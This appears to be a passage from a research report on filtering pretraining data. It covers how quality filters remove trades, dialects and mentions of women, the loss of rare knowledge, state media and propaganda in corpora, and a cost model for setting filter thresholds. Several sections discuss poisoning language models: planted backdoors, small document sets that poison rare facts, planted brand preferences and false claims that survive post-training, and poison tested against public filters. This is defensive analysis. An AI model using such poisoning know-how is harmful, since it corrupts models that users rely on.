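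A model that can look things up depends less on its training data. In one experiment, researchers gave older open models three paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia with each question, and accuracy rose most on questions about rare facts. A page that a developer filters out of the training data is still on the web, and a search might find it. But a search can also find a poisoned page, and the search program in the experiment was slightly worse at finding text for questions about rare facts.

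### Quilters, home inspectors and websites from Asia

Finding out which subjects filtering harms most requires knowing who wrote the pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from the pages on which website owners describe themselves. It uses 10.3 million English-language sites with an "about" page, found in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and pairs each "about" page with one other random page from the same site.

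Software extracted each site's topic, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, the owner's occupation and the country from the "about" pages. The team then ran ten filters on the randomly picked pages. These were ordinary quality and language filters of the kind developers use for pretraining, and none checked for poison.

Nine of the ten filters score pages. For these, the team removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, or slightly fewer where many pages tied. The tenth filter, the set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, checks length, repetition, symbols and common English words. It has its own cut-offs and removed about 28% of pages.

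| Filter | Pages removed overall | Topic removed most | Occupation or role removed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher rules | about 28% | Women's fashion, 47% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Classifier: Wikipedia, books and popular links | 10% | Homes, 21% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | 10% | Property, 20% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Classifier: pages cited by Wikipedia | 10% | Personal blogs, 21% | Quilter, 25% |
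| Classifier: Wikipedia | 10% | Cleaning services, 22% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | 10% | Women's fashion, 24% | Jewellery designer, 17% |
| Language identifier: fastText | 10% | Women's fashion, 21% | Lighting designer, 19% |
| Language identifier: CLD2 | 5.2% | Equipment, 13% | Laureate, 13% |
| Language identifier: CLD3 | 10% | Women's fashion, 19% | Lighting designer, 24% |
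| Language identifier: langdetect | 8.7% | Online shops, 11% | Production designer, 11% |

Two of the classifiers removed home inspectors' pages at about three times the average rate. A home inspector's site may be mostly advertising, but it may also explain how to tell rising damp from damp caused by a leaking gutter, which few encyclopedia articles cover. Which sites scored highly depended on the classifier's reference texts. The classifier based on Reddit links gave high scores to news sites and software developers, and the one based on Wikipedia gave them to universities, film and music.

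Academic writing can do well under filtering, while crafts and trades do badly. Lucy and colleagues found that all five quality filters that give scores tended to rate pages lower when the owner's occupation had less prestige, though the effect was small but statistically significant. Pages with more technical vocabulary tended to score even higher in occupations that a filter already favoured, but no higher, or lower still, in the least favoured ones. The beekeeper's log would probably belong to the second group.

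The differences between regions were smaller for most filters. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. The language identifier CLD2, however, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia, although every page in the study had already passed a loose check for English. This was partly because of mixed languages and local names, which also cause identifiers to make errors elsewhere. Eastern Asian sites were also unusually likely to sell equipment, a low-scoring topic, but all four language identifiers still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team adjusted for topic and length.

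Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even within the same topic, although the team had predicted that they would keep more of organisations' polished text. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

A filter can remove many pages without losing much knowledge. Many of the low-scoring fashion and shop pages were product lists that had probably relied on pictures, and a model would learn little from them. Some website owners would also rather not have their text used for training. However, the study tested each filter separately, so a real pipeline that combines filters could lose more than any figure in the table.

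### What happens to models trained on filtered text

*AboutMe* counts the pages that filters remove, but only training can show what a model loses without them. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large set of public experiments of this kind. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered versions of two corpora, then fine-tuned them on question-answering tasks from many fields and compared the results.

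Removing text that a classifier rated as low quality improved the models' answers overall, even though it left less text to train on. It also made them more likely to produce toxic language. Removing toxic text made the models less toxic but worse at answering questions. One reason may be that low-quality text and toxic text overlap less than one would expect. The most toxic documents in these corpora had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones. The benefits of quality filtering were hard to predict from the text it removed.

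Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources, such as books, web pages or academic papers. The best models were trained on every source. The team recommends including varied sources generously, even those that have little to do with the developer's intended tasks.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens. The loosest filter kept 50.4% of the tokens, and the strictest, which reproduced the DataComp-LM pipeline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, and measured how well the models predicted clean English text from other corpora.

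The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. An English-language filter would have kept only 28.2% of that sample, so it would have removed most of the text that helped the models predict clean English.

Mohri and colleagues then added documents with all their words in random order. This hurt small models but improved larger ones, given enough training. They suggest that shuffled documents still carry information because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", remain in the same document. Adding documents made of random letters did little harm to larger models.

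No developer yet has enough computing power to follow this advice on the full web. Larger collections of text require bigger models and longer training before filtering stops helping. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, that point is projected at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run the paper cites. With less computing power, filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of various sizes on 172 billion tokens, and the models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks than those trained on a random selection.

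The result is also weaker evidence about rare knowledge than it may seem. At the strictest setting, the filtered version had only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on the same text many times. Models trained on the unfiltered sample may have done better because it contained more text of every kind, rather than because of its rare facts. The tests measured average prediction and performance on common benchmarks, and included no questions about anything like the flood.

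The exception that matters for security is fluent false statements, which Mohri and colleagues expect to do harm however large the model is. Their example is a corpus that often names Copenhagen as the capital of France. They argue that such text is uncommon on the web. In a small check of documents related to exam questions in four subjects, documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one.

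That ratio protects well-known facts better than rare ones. An attacker's 250 documents cannot outnumber the pages that call Paris the capital of France, but they easily outnumber 50 pages about a flood. So rare facts, which are the easiest to filter out, are also the easiest to poison. The tests with random letters did not look for backdoors, so they do not show that planted gibberish is harmless.

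### Removing one subject on purpose

Several teams have removed a dangerous subject from a model's training data and found that the model's other knowledge stayed largely intact. None of their filters targeted poisoned data, but these are the best experiments on how much removing one subject harms a model's knowledge of others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They had a language model list technical terms from papers on the subject, and removed every document containing at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% for a shorter final stage. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

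A blocklist like this is crude. For another version of the final stage, the team passed the documents it flagged to a trained classifier, which judged almost half of them harmless. Even so, the model trained with the blocklist alone did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code, mathematics and prose did not drop significantly.

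The most precise result concerns proteins rather than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models on protein sequences with and without those from viruses. The models learn to fill in missing parts of a sequence, much as a language model predicts words.

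| Study | Effect on the removed subject | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Close to chance on questions without listed options | Little change on general tests |
| Chen and colleagues | A third of above-chance accuracy lost | No significant drop |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Clearly worse on viral proteins | Loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats |

For comparison, the gap on viral proteins was around fifty times as large, at 0.36–0.44 nats in models with 650 million parameters. A nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with natural logarithms.

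These results are reassuring about a model's general ability after a tenth of the corpus is removed, but they show that text on other subjects makes up for only part of the loss in the removed subject. As Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. Similarly, if a poison filter removed most writing about beekeeping, the model would probably know much less about bees and otherwise seem fine.

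Filtering also reduced knowledge of the removed subject more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes single tokens instead of whole documents, reports the same trend in language models. This trend fits the prediction from the recall curve that a larger model has more rare knowledge to lose.

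### What broad benchmarks can miss

MMLU, the general knowledge test that both language-model teams used, covers 57 academic and professional topics, so any one rare subject has little effect on the score. If 2% of a test's questions depend on knowledge that a filter has partly removed, and accuracy on those questions falls by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues report a measurement error of 0.4 points for their test of harmful knowledge, so a developer could easily mistake such a loss for noise.

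The real share may be well below 2%. Even in TriviaQA, a collection of pub-quiz questions, most questions are about things that appear in 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, according to Kandpal and colleagues. Few are about facts that appear in only a few dozen. A more sensitive test would group questions by how many supporting documents each had before filtering, and report accuracy for each group. Researchers who study long-tail knowledge already do this, but the three studies of dangerous knowledge did not.

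Researchers have also tested subjects close to the one they removed, but the evidence is disputed. Chen and colleagues varied the strictness of their filter and found that making it too strict mainly weakened the model in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the setting they chose, this effect was not significant, but two thirds of the harmful knowledge remained. Sceptics conclude that a filter strict enough to make a capable model useless to a weapon-maker would remove a wide range of legitimate science, and that a capable model could work out or look up some of the missing knowledge anyway.

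*Deep Ignorance* supports a more hopeful view, since its models lost most of the targeted knowledge but kept their knowledge of school and college biology. However, the team left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because they overlapped too much with the targeted material. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the test therefore did not cover the legitimate knowledge most at risk. O'Brien (2026) has since worried that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture, but the concern is that attackers can restore the missing knowledge, not that filtering removes too much.

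The choice of filter can matter more than its strictness. Chen and colleagues ran a preliminary test of classifiers on documents written by a language model. The classifier that did best didn't help in pretraining, and when they added it as a second check, the pretrained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. Performance on synthetic documents was evidently a poor predictor of performance on real web pages, and a poison filter tuned on synthetic attacks could have the same problem.

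Supporters of filtering point out that a developer can replace what a filter removes. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in the final stage, they filled the gaps with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This works for biology because harmless biology text is plentiful. But if a filter removes the only record of how a treatment worked on one beekeeper's hives, the developer has no substitute for it.

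## Whose views and values are removed?

A filter can remove text by members of a group, text about a group, or text that argues for an unpopular view. Any of these losses can happen without the others. The C4 blocklist removed pages labelled as African American English at almost seven times the rate of pages labelled as White-aligned English, whatever the pages were about. A filter that removes a news report on a same-sex wedding removes text about gay people, even if a straight journalist wrote it in standard English. A filter might also remove an unpopular view written in standard English, such as a retired engineer's argument that the drainage board caused the village's 1953 flood by neglecting a sluice gate, when every official history blames the storm.

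Researchers have measured how some filters treat text about groups of people, but not how filters built to remove poison do. They know less about how filters treat unpopular views, which matter more for security because belief manipulation attacks use opinions as the poison.

### Mentions of gay people and of women

Dodge and colleagues looked for 22 sets of words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion in the pages that the C4 blocklist had kept or removed. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance:

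PMI = log [ p(word and removal) ÷ (p(word) × p(removal)) ]

A value above zero means the blocklist removed pages with the word more often than average. Words for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity. The team read a random sample of 50 removed documents. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were not offensive or sexual, and of those that mentioned "gay", 36% were not. Several were about marriage or dating. The blocklist contains the word "sex", so it may have removed some pages simply because they discussed same-sex marriage.

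In this small sample, the list mostly removed the kind of text its users wanted to remove. But it also removed inoffensive pages, which are the ones a model could learn from about gay people's ordinary lives.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran a similar test on named people. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and used software to find people's names. They looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikidata, a public collection of facts. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

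| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate speech word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier: Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier: fastText | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier: profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
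| Quality classifier: Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier: pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed a larger share of all mentions of women than of all mentions of men. Both quality filters, which cut far more text, removed a larger share of the mentions of men. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. On these figures, the C4 word list would lower that to 21.2%, and the classifier based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%.

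The harm filters' bias against women is therefore consistent but small in this test. It could be larger in practice, because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists to single sentences, while C4's developers deleted whole pages. The filters also removed mentions of some occupations much more often than others. Among Western women, they removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although that occupation is not among the most common in the unfiltered text. The method covers only people with a Wikipedia page, so it cannot measure what happens to text about ordinary women.

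The choice of filter strongly affects which text a developer loses. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The hate speech list most often matched "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so it could flag a history of slavery or an ordinary biography. A developer also can't rely on a quality filter to remove offensive text, since the Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that a harm filter had flagged.

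Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping out harmful text, from word lists to the developer's own safety policy. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 mention none. Google's report on Gemini mentions filtering "based on our policies". Few developers had checked how their filters affected minorities. *Dolma* is an exception, and reports testing its toxicity classifier on several English dialects.

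### When the poison is an opinion

Biased claims in fluent prose often survived filtering and rephrasing in the tests described earlier. The best-known suspected attempt to plant such claims is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the network has published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. The sites copy all their posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram, and official websites.

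The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for this material in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy.

To find out whether such text gets into models, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, in the version without post-training. They gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so they tested older material:

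| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article by RT, a Russian state outlet, on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Site run by Doppelgänger, a covert Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Empty pages, in those checked | No |
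| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, in several cases |

The Glassbridge news pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so a design choice kept them out. The Doppelgänger pages were readable, but Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

The audit does not establish DFRLab's conclusion that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. A model that reproduces an article from its first sentence was trained on that text, but it might not repeat the article's claim when someone asks about biological laboratories. And 40,000 pages are very few in an archive that adds roughly 2 billion with each release, although they could matter more on subjects that few other sites cover.

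### Do a corpus's views survive post-training?

The best evidence that they can comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They began with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had written or selected. Some came from newspapers that had printed government scripts, and the rest came from a Communist Party study app. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

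About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

To test the effect of such text, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three collections: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or random Chinese web pages. They gave each model standard post-training in English and asked it questions about China in Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

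Random web pages also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent, so some of the effect came from training on Chinese text in general. The content also mattered. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 random pages answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democratic country.

The slant therefore survived ordinary post-training. The effect may be weaker in a real pretraining run, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese and the added articles came at the end of pretraining, with no other text mixed in.

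Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on other subjects. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. The less free a country's press was, the more pro-government models' answers in its language tended to be. These are correlations, and the team accepts that each result alone could have a more innocent explanation.

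The false claims that Zhang and colleagues planted and the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also persisted through post-training, which suggests that post-training does not fully replace the views in a corpus. If adding a few thousand articles from one side can change a model's answers, removing the other side's articles probably can too, though none of these experiments tested that.

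### Telling a campaign from a minority view

A developer might want to remove the Pravda network's articles and keep the engineer's page about the sluice gate. Both contradict most published accounts, so the developer needs a criterion other than agreement with those accounts. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it to discredit media they oppose. The table lists some possible criteria, with illustrative examples of where each could fail.

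| Criterion | What it could catch | What it could miss | Legitimate text it could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: many sites carry the same text | Pravda's copied posts | A single persuasive article | News agency reports in local papers |
| Automation: software produced the text | Mass-produced articles | Propaganda written by staff | Machine-translated patents |
| Concealed origin: the publisher hides its identity | Front organisations | RT, which uses its own name | Anonymous dissidents |
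| Ownership: a state controls the outlet | RT | Copies on private sites | Broadcasters for exiles, the main news source in a small language |
| Content: the claims are false or extreme | Checkable falsehoods | A slanted selection of true facts | The engineer's page |

A filter that removes coordinated text could also remove writing by people who aren't part of a campaign. Only 12% of the documents that matched Chinese state articles came from a known government or news site. Many of the others presumably came from people and businesses repeating official language. Waight and colleagues suggest that some came from foreign outlets quoting the articles, so a critical report could match too. Dissidents may also copy a banned article to many sites so that censors can't easily delete it, which produces the same pattern as a campaign.

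Health authorities coordinate their wording too. In a smaller case study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that official health information influences models much as state media do. A filter that removed text because many institutions repeat it would remove sound medical advice along with propaganda.

A strict rule against automated text would remove the English edition of a small exile newspaper that uses machine translation because it can't afford a translator. It would also remove technical knowledge that may be available in English nowhere else. Google's patent site supplied more tokens to C4 than any other website, and Dodge and colleagues found that more than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Google translates such patents by machine, but some applicants supply their own translations, so the share of machine-translated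 patents is somewhat lower.

*Origin.* A rule against concealed origins would not remove the RT article, the one piece of Russian propaganda that DFRLab got a model to reproduce. A developer could instead remove every outlet that a government controls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show what would be lost. It identifies 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2 and labels them with State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control each outlet. The last column below is the product of the other two.

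| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets | All pages that the rule would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |

In English, all state media together make up only 0.2–0.6% of pages. A developer who judged the rule by its effect on English would greatly underestimate its effect on Uyghur. A cruder rule against all publicly funded media would also remove 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, most of them probably from the BBC.

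The "controlled" label also covers more than authoritarian propaganda. It applies to Al Jazeera and to three broadcasters that the US government set up to reach people whose own press is censored: Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia. State Media Monitor moved these US broadcasters from "independent" to "controlled" in 2025. A developer who followed the new label would remove about 9 million more archived English pages than under the old one, including articles written long before the change. Li, Haider and colleagues stress that the labels are not judgements of accuracy.

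Removing one news outlet can also change what a model learns to associate with a group of people. In C4 as a whole, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues found no such gap in articles from Al Jazeera, so deleting them would remove some of the corpus's more balanced text about Arabs.

There is still a case for limiting controlled outlets, because their share of state media pages in English crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers opting out of crawling, which cut the number of independent pages several-fold. So even an unfiltered recent crawl may overrepresent governments that make their news freely available.

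But ownership is a poor guide to where state messages appear. A companion page to the Chinese study, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, reports that government sites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. At most 12% of the matching documents come from those sites, so a rule that deleted every government site would remove at most 12% of the matches. Government sites supply about as many documents as there are matches, so at most about 12% of the deleted documents would be matches. Some of the other deleted pages may contain state messages that the two article collections missed, but others are probably court notices and local announcements.

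A fact-checker can easily refute the claim that California is larger than Texas. Li, Haider and colleagues quote a Russian state article in which Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one in which Russia "annexed" it. Deciding what to do with these sentences is harder, because both describe the same event and whoever trains the classifier has to choose which wording counts as contamination. The engineer's claim about the sluice gate might be correct, but a classifier that compares it with other sources will mark it as false if they all repeat the official account.

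Thin coverage helps propagandists and anyone else who wants to poison a rare fact. The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models that search the web before answering. Both often repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. The test concerned search rather than pretraining, but the same difficulty arises in both. When few independent sources exist, an honest local reporter and a propagandist may each be the only source for a claim.

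None of these criteria is reliable alone, but the Pravda network meets several at once, while an anonymous dissident might meet one or two. The network's sites copy the same sources in bulk, and investigators have traced them to a company in occupied Crimea that the European Union has since sanctioned. A corpus would lose very little of value if developers blocked the 88 known sites, because they publish nothing original. GDI suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of such sites, but a list only works after someone has identified the operation, and it doesn't catch copies on other sites.

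### Where security screening includes approved values

Anyone who filters by content has to decide which views are acceptable, and may come to treat the others as contamination. Zhang Miao and Wang Jingxuan (2026) give an example in *数据攻防战里的矛与盾* ("Spear and shield in the battle over data"), an article in *China Youth Daily*, the newspaper of China's Communist Youth League. Much of the article is about ordinary data security problems, such as mislabelled medical scans and companies that plant advertising for chatbots to repeat. But they also describe a "more sensitive" kind of pollution that can lead a model into ideological errors.

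Their example comes from Jiang Cheng, who has labelled data for ten years and whose team is training a language model. Jiang says foreign models sometimes gave equivocal answers to questions about ethnic groups. The team looks for official sources of data. It also checks samples of openly available data by hand and uses a model to score the data on grammar, relevance, values, safety and factual accuracy.

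With a scoring system like this, a false statement and a disapproved opinion about an ethnic minority can both count against a document. Pang Wenbo, a college teacher who trains data cleaners, also lists "political sensitivity" among the first qualities they need, alongside ethics and ahead of logical thinking. These two people give no figures for how much text was removed, so their accounts can't show how common the practice is. They do confirm that at least one team screens for approved values and security in the same process. A preference for official sources would probably matter most in languages such as Uyghur, where state media already supply almost 18% of web pages.

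Developers elsewhere also make value judgments when they filter. If a developer publishes neither its safety policy nor the text it removed, outsiders can't check whether it screened for political views, though keeping the policy private is not evidence that it did.

### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

A developer may not have to remove every objectionable page to get a well-behaved model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, about 20 billion tokens. To this they added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, making up as much as 25% of the mix. They then compared several ways of making the models less toxic.

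One was steering, which changes a model's internal representations while it generates text. The team found directions in those representations that corresponded to toxic text and pushed the model away from them. The scores below come from one of their two tests and run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
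| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but after each treatment in the table it was the less toxic of the two.

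Li, Chen and colleagues think this happens because a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has encountered more examples of it. They measure how far a feature i overlaps with others by its entanglement:

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Here v is the direction, with length 1, in which the model represents a feature. An entanglement of 1 means that two features share a direction, so suppressing one also suppresses or distorts the other. In a very small artificial model, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers applied to the models' representations recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

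With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and it rose again beyond that. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, although weak steering hardly did. The models were small, and the best proportion could be quite different for a large one.

The experiment measured toxicity, not opinions, and its method offers little help against hidden poison. The team could steer the models because they had thousands of examples that people had labelled toxic or harmless. A developer who already knows about a false story, such as the one about biological laboratories, could collect labelled examples of it and try the same approach. But if an attacker has planted a preference for a printer brand and nobody has noticed, the developer has no examples to use to find the steering direction.

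## How should security be weighed against coverage?

A stricter filter stops more attacks but also removes more clean text from the training data. To compare these effects, a developer has to measure them on the same scale, and nobody appears to have published such a calculation for a pretraining corpus. Even a rough calculation helps separate the questions that experiments could answer from those that depend on values.

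### A decision model

Let t be the filter's threshold, where a higher t removes more text. The expected cost of choosing t is

cost(t) = Σᵢ qᵢ × sᵢ(t) × hᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼ × dⱼ(t)

and the best threshold is the one with the lowest cost. The sum over i covers kinds of attack, such as a backdoor in an agent or a planted preference for a printer brand. For each kind, q is the chance that somebody tries it, s(t) is the chance that the attempt succeeds despite the filter, and h is the harm that a success would do. The sum over j covers groups of people, such as the speakers of a dialect or beekeepers. For each group, d(t) is how much less useful the model becomes to them because of the clean text that the filter removed, and w is how heavily the developer counts that loss.

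Xu and colleagues use a smaller version of this idea in their defence for tables of personal data. They score a retrained model on its accuracy and subtract a penalty if its unfairness towards a subgroup exceeds a fixed limit. Unfairness within the limit doesn't lower the score, whereas the formula above counts every loss.

| Term | What a developer can find out today |
|---|---|
| q, chance of an attempt | Very little, because few real attacks are known |
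| s(t), chance of success | Results for known attacks, but not for new ones |
| h, harm of a success | A rough estimate, once the model's uses are clear |
| d(t), loss to a group | The share of the group's text removed, but seldom the effect on the model |
| w, weight of a group | Nothing, because this is a value judgement |

Known attacks give little help in estimating how likely it is that a pretraining corpus will be poisoned. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes three real attacks in its guidelines *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to a virus-sharing platform so that a malware-scanning service would misclassify that family of programs. All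 three systems kept learning from new data after release, and none of the attacks involved a pretraining corpus. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. But a good backdoor stays hidden, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

A developer can measure part of d(t) now by running the filter on samples of text from known groups and recording how much it removes from each. It is harder to estimate how much usefulness a group loses at a given removal rate. A group with little text probably loses more from a 40% cut than a group with a lot. For some groups d(t) is negative, as with Swahili, where filtering improved the models Penedo and colleagues trained.

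Any developer who tunes a filter gives weights to different groups' text, even without choosing them deliberately. Tuning on the overall false positive rate counts every document equally, so a dialect with 100,000 documents in a billion gets a ten-thousandth of the total weight. Counting every speaker equally, or giving extra weight to people who have the least text, would give a different threshold from the same data.

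### Why the best threshold depends on the model's use

Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody attacks a given training run. The table compares a writing assistant, where a successful attack does 100 units of harm, with an agent that runs commands on company computers, where a successful attack does 2,000. All the numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Chance that an attack succeeds | Weighted loss to groups | Total cost, writing assistant | Total cost, agent |
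|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 50% | 5 | 10 | 105 |
| Medium | 30% | 12 | 15 | 72 |
| Strict | 20% | 40 | 42 | 80 |

The loose filter is best for the writing assistant and the medium one for the agent. The strict filter is best only if a successful attack does more than 2,800 units of harm. The right choice therefore depends largely on how the model will be used, which the developer of a general-purpose model may not fully know at pretraining.

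A larger h justifies a stricter filter only if strictness lowers s. If the attacker has tested the poison against a public copy of the filter, so that half of all attacks succeed at every threshold, the agent's total costs are 105, 112 and 140, and the loose filter is best however much harm an attack would do. Knowing how many attacks a stricter setting would stop is therefore more useful than knowing how bad an attack would be, which is what people often argue about when they discuss thresholds.

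### Comparing filters before thresholds

NIST recommends plotting defences against each other on every property that matters, such as accuracy and resistance to attack. If one defence is better than another on one property and no worse on the rest, the developer can discard the worse one without deciding which properties matter most. The remaining defences form what economists call the Pareto front, and NIST notes that usually no point on it is mathematically best.

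Li and colleagues, who built the TraceGuard filter for captioned images, report comparisons that come close to this. The RoCLIP and RobustIT defences change how the model trains instead of removing data beforehand.

| Attack | Defence | Fall in the attack's success measure | Change in performance on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | TraceGuard | 19.8 points | −0.5 points |
| MM-Poison | RoCLIP | 20.8 points | −59.0 points |
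| MP-Nav | TraceGuard | 93.7 points | −14.2 points |
| MP-Nav | RobustIT | 94.3 points | −36.8 points |

RoCLIP gives one point more protection against MM-Poison, which keeps it on the Pareto front, but few developers would give up 58 points of ordinary performance for that.

Li and colleagues also checked whether their results came just from deleting so much data. For an attack called BadCLIP++, they removed as many examples as their filter had, but chose them at random or by ordinary measures such as how well a picture matches its caption. The attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time, compared with about 4% after their own filter. In another test, their filter raised performance on clean tasks from 39.5% to 50.3%, while removing as many examples at random hardly changed it.

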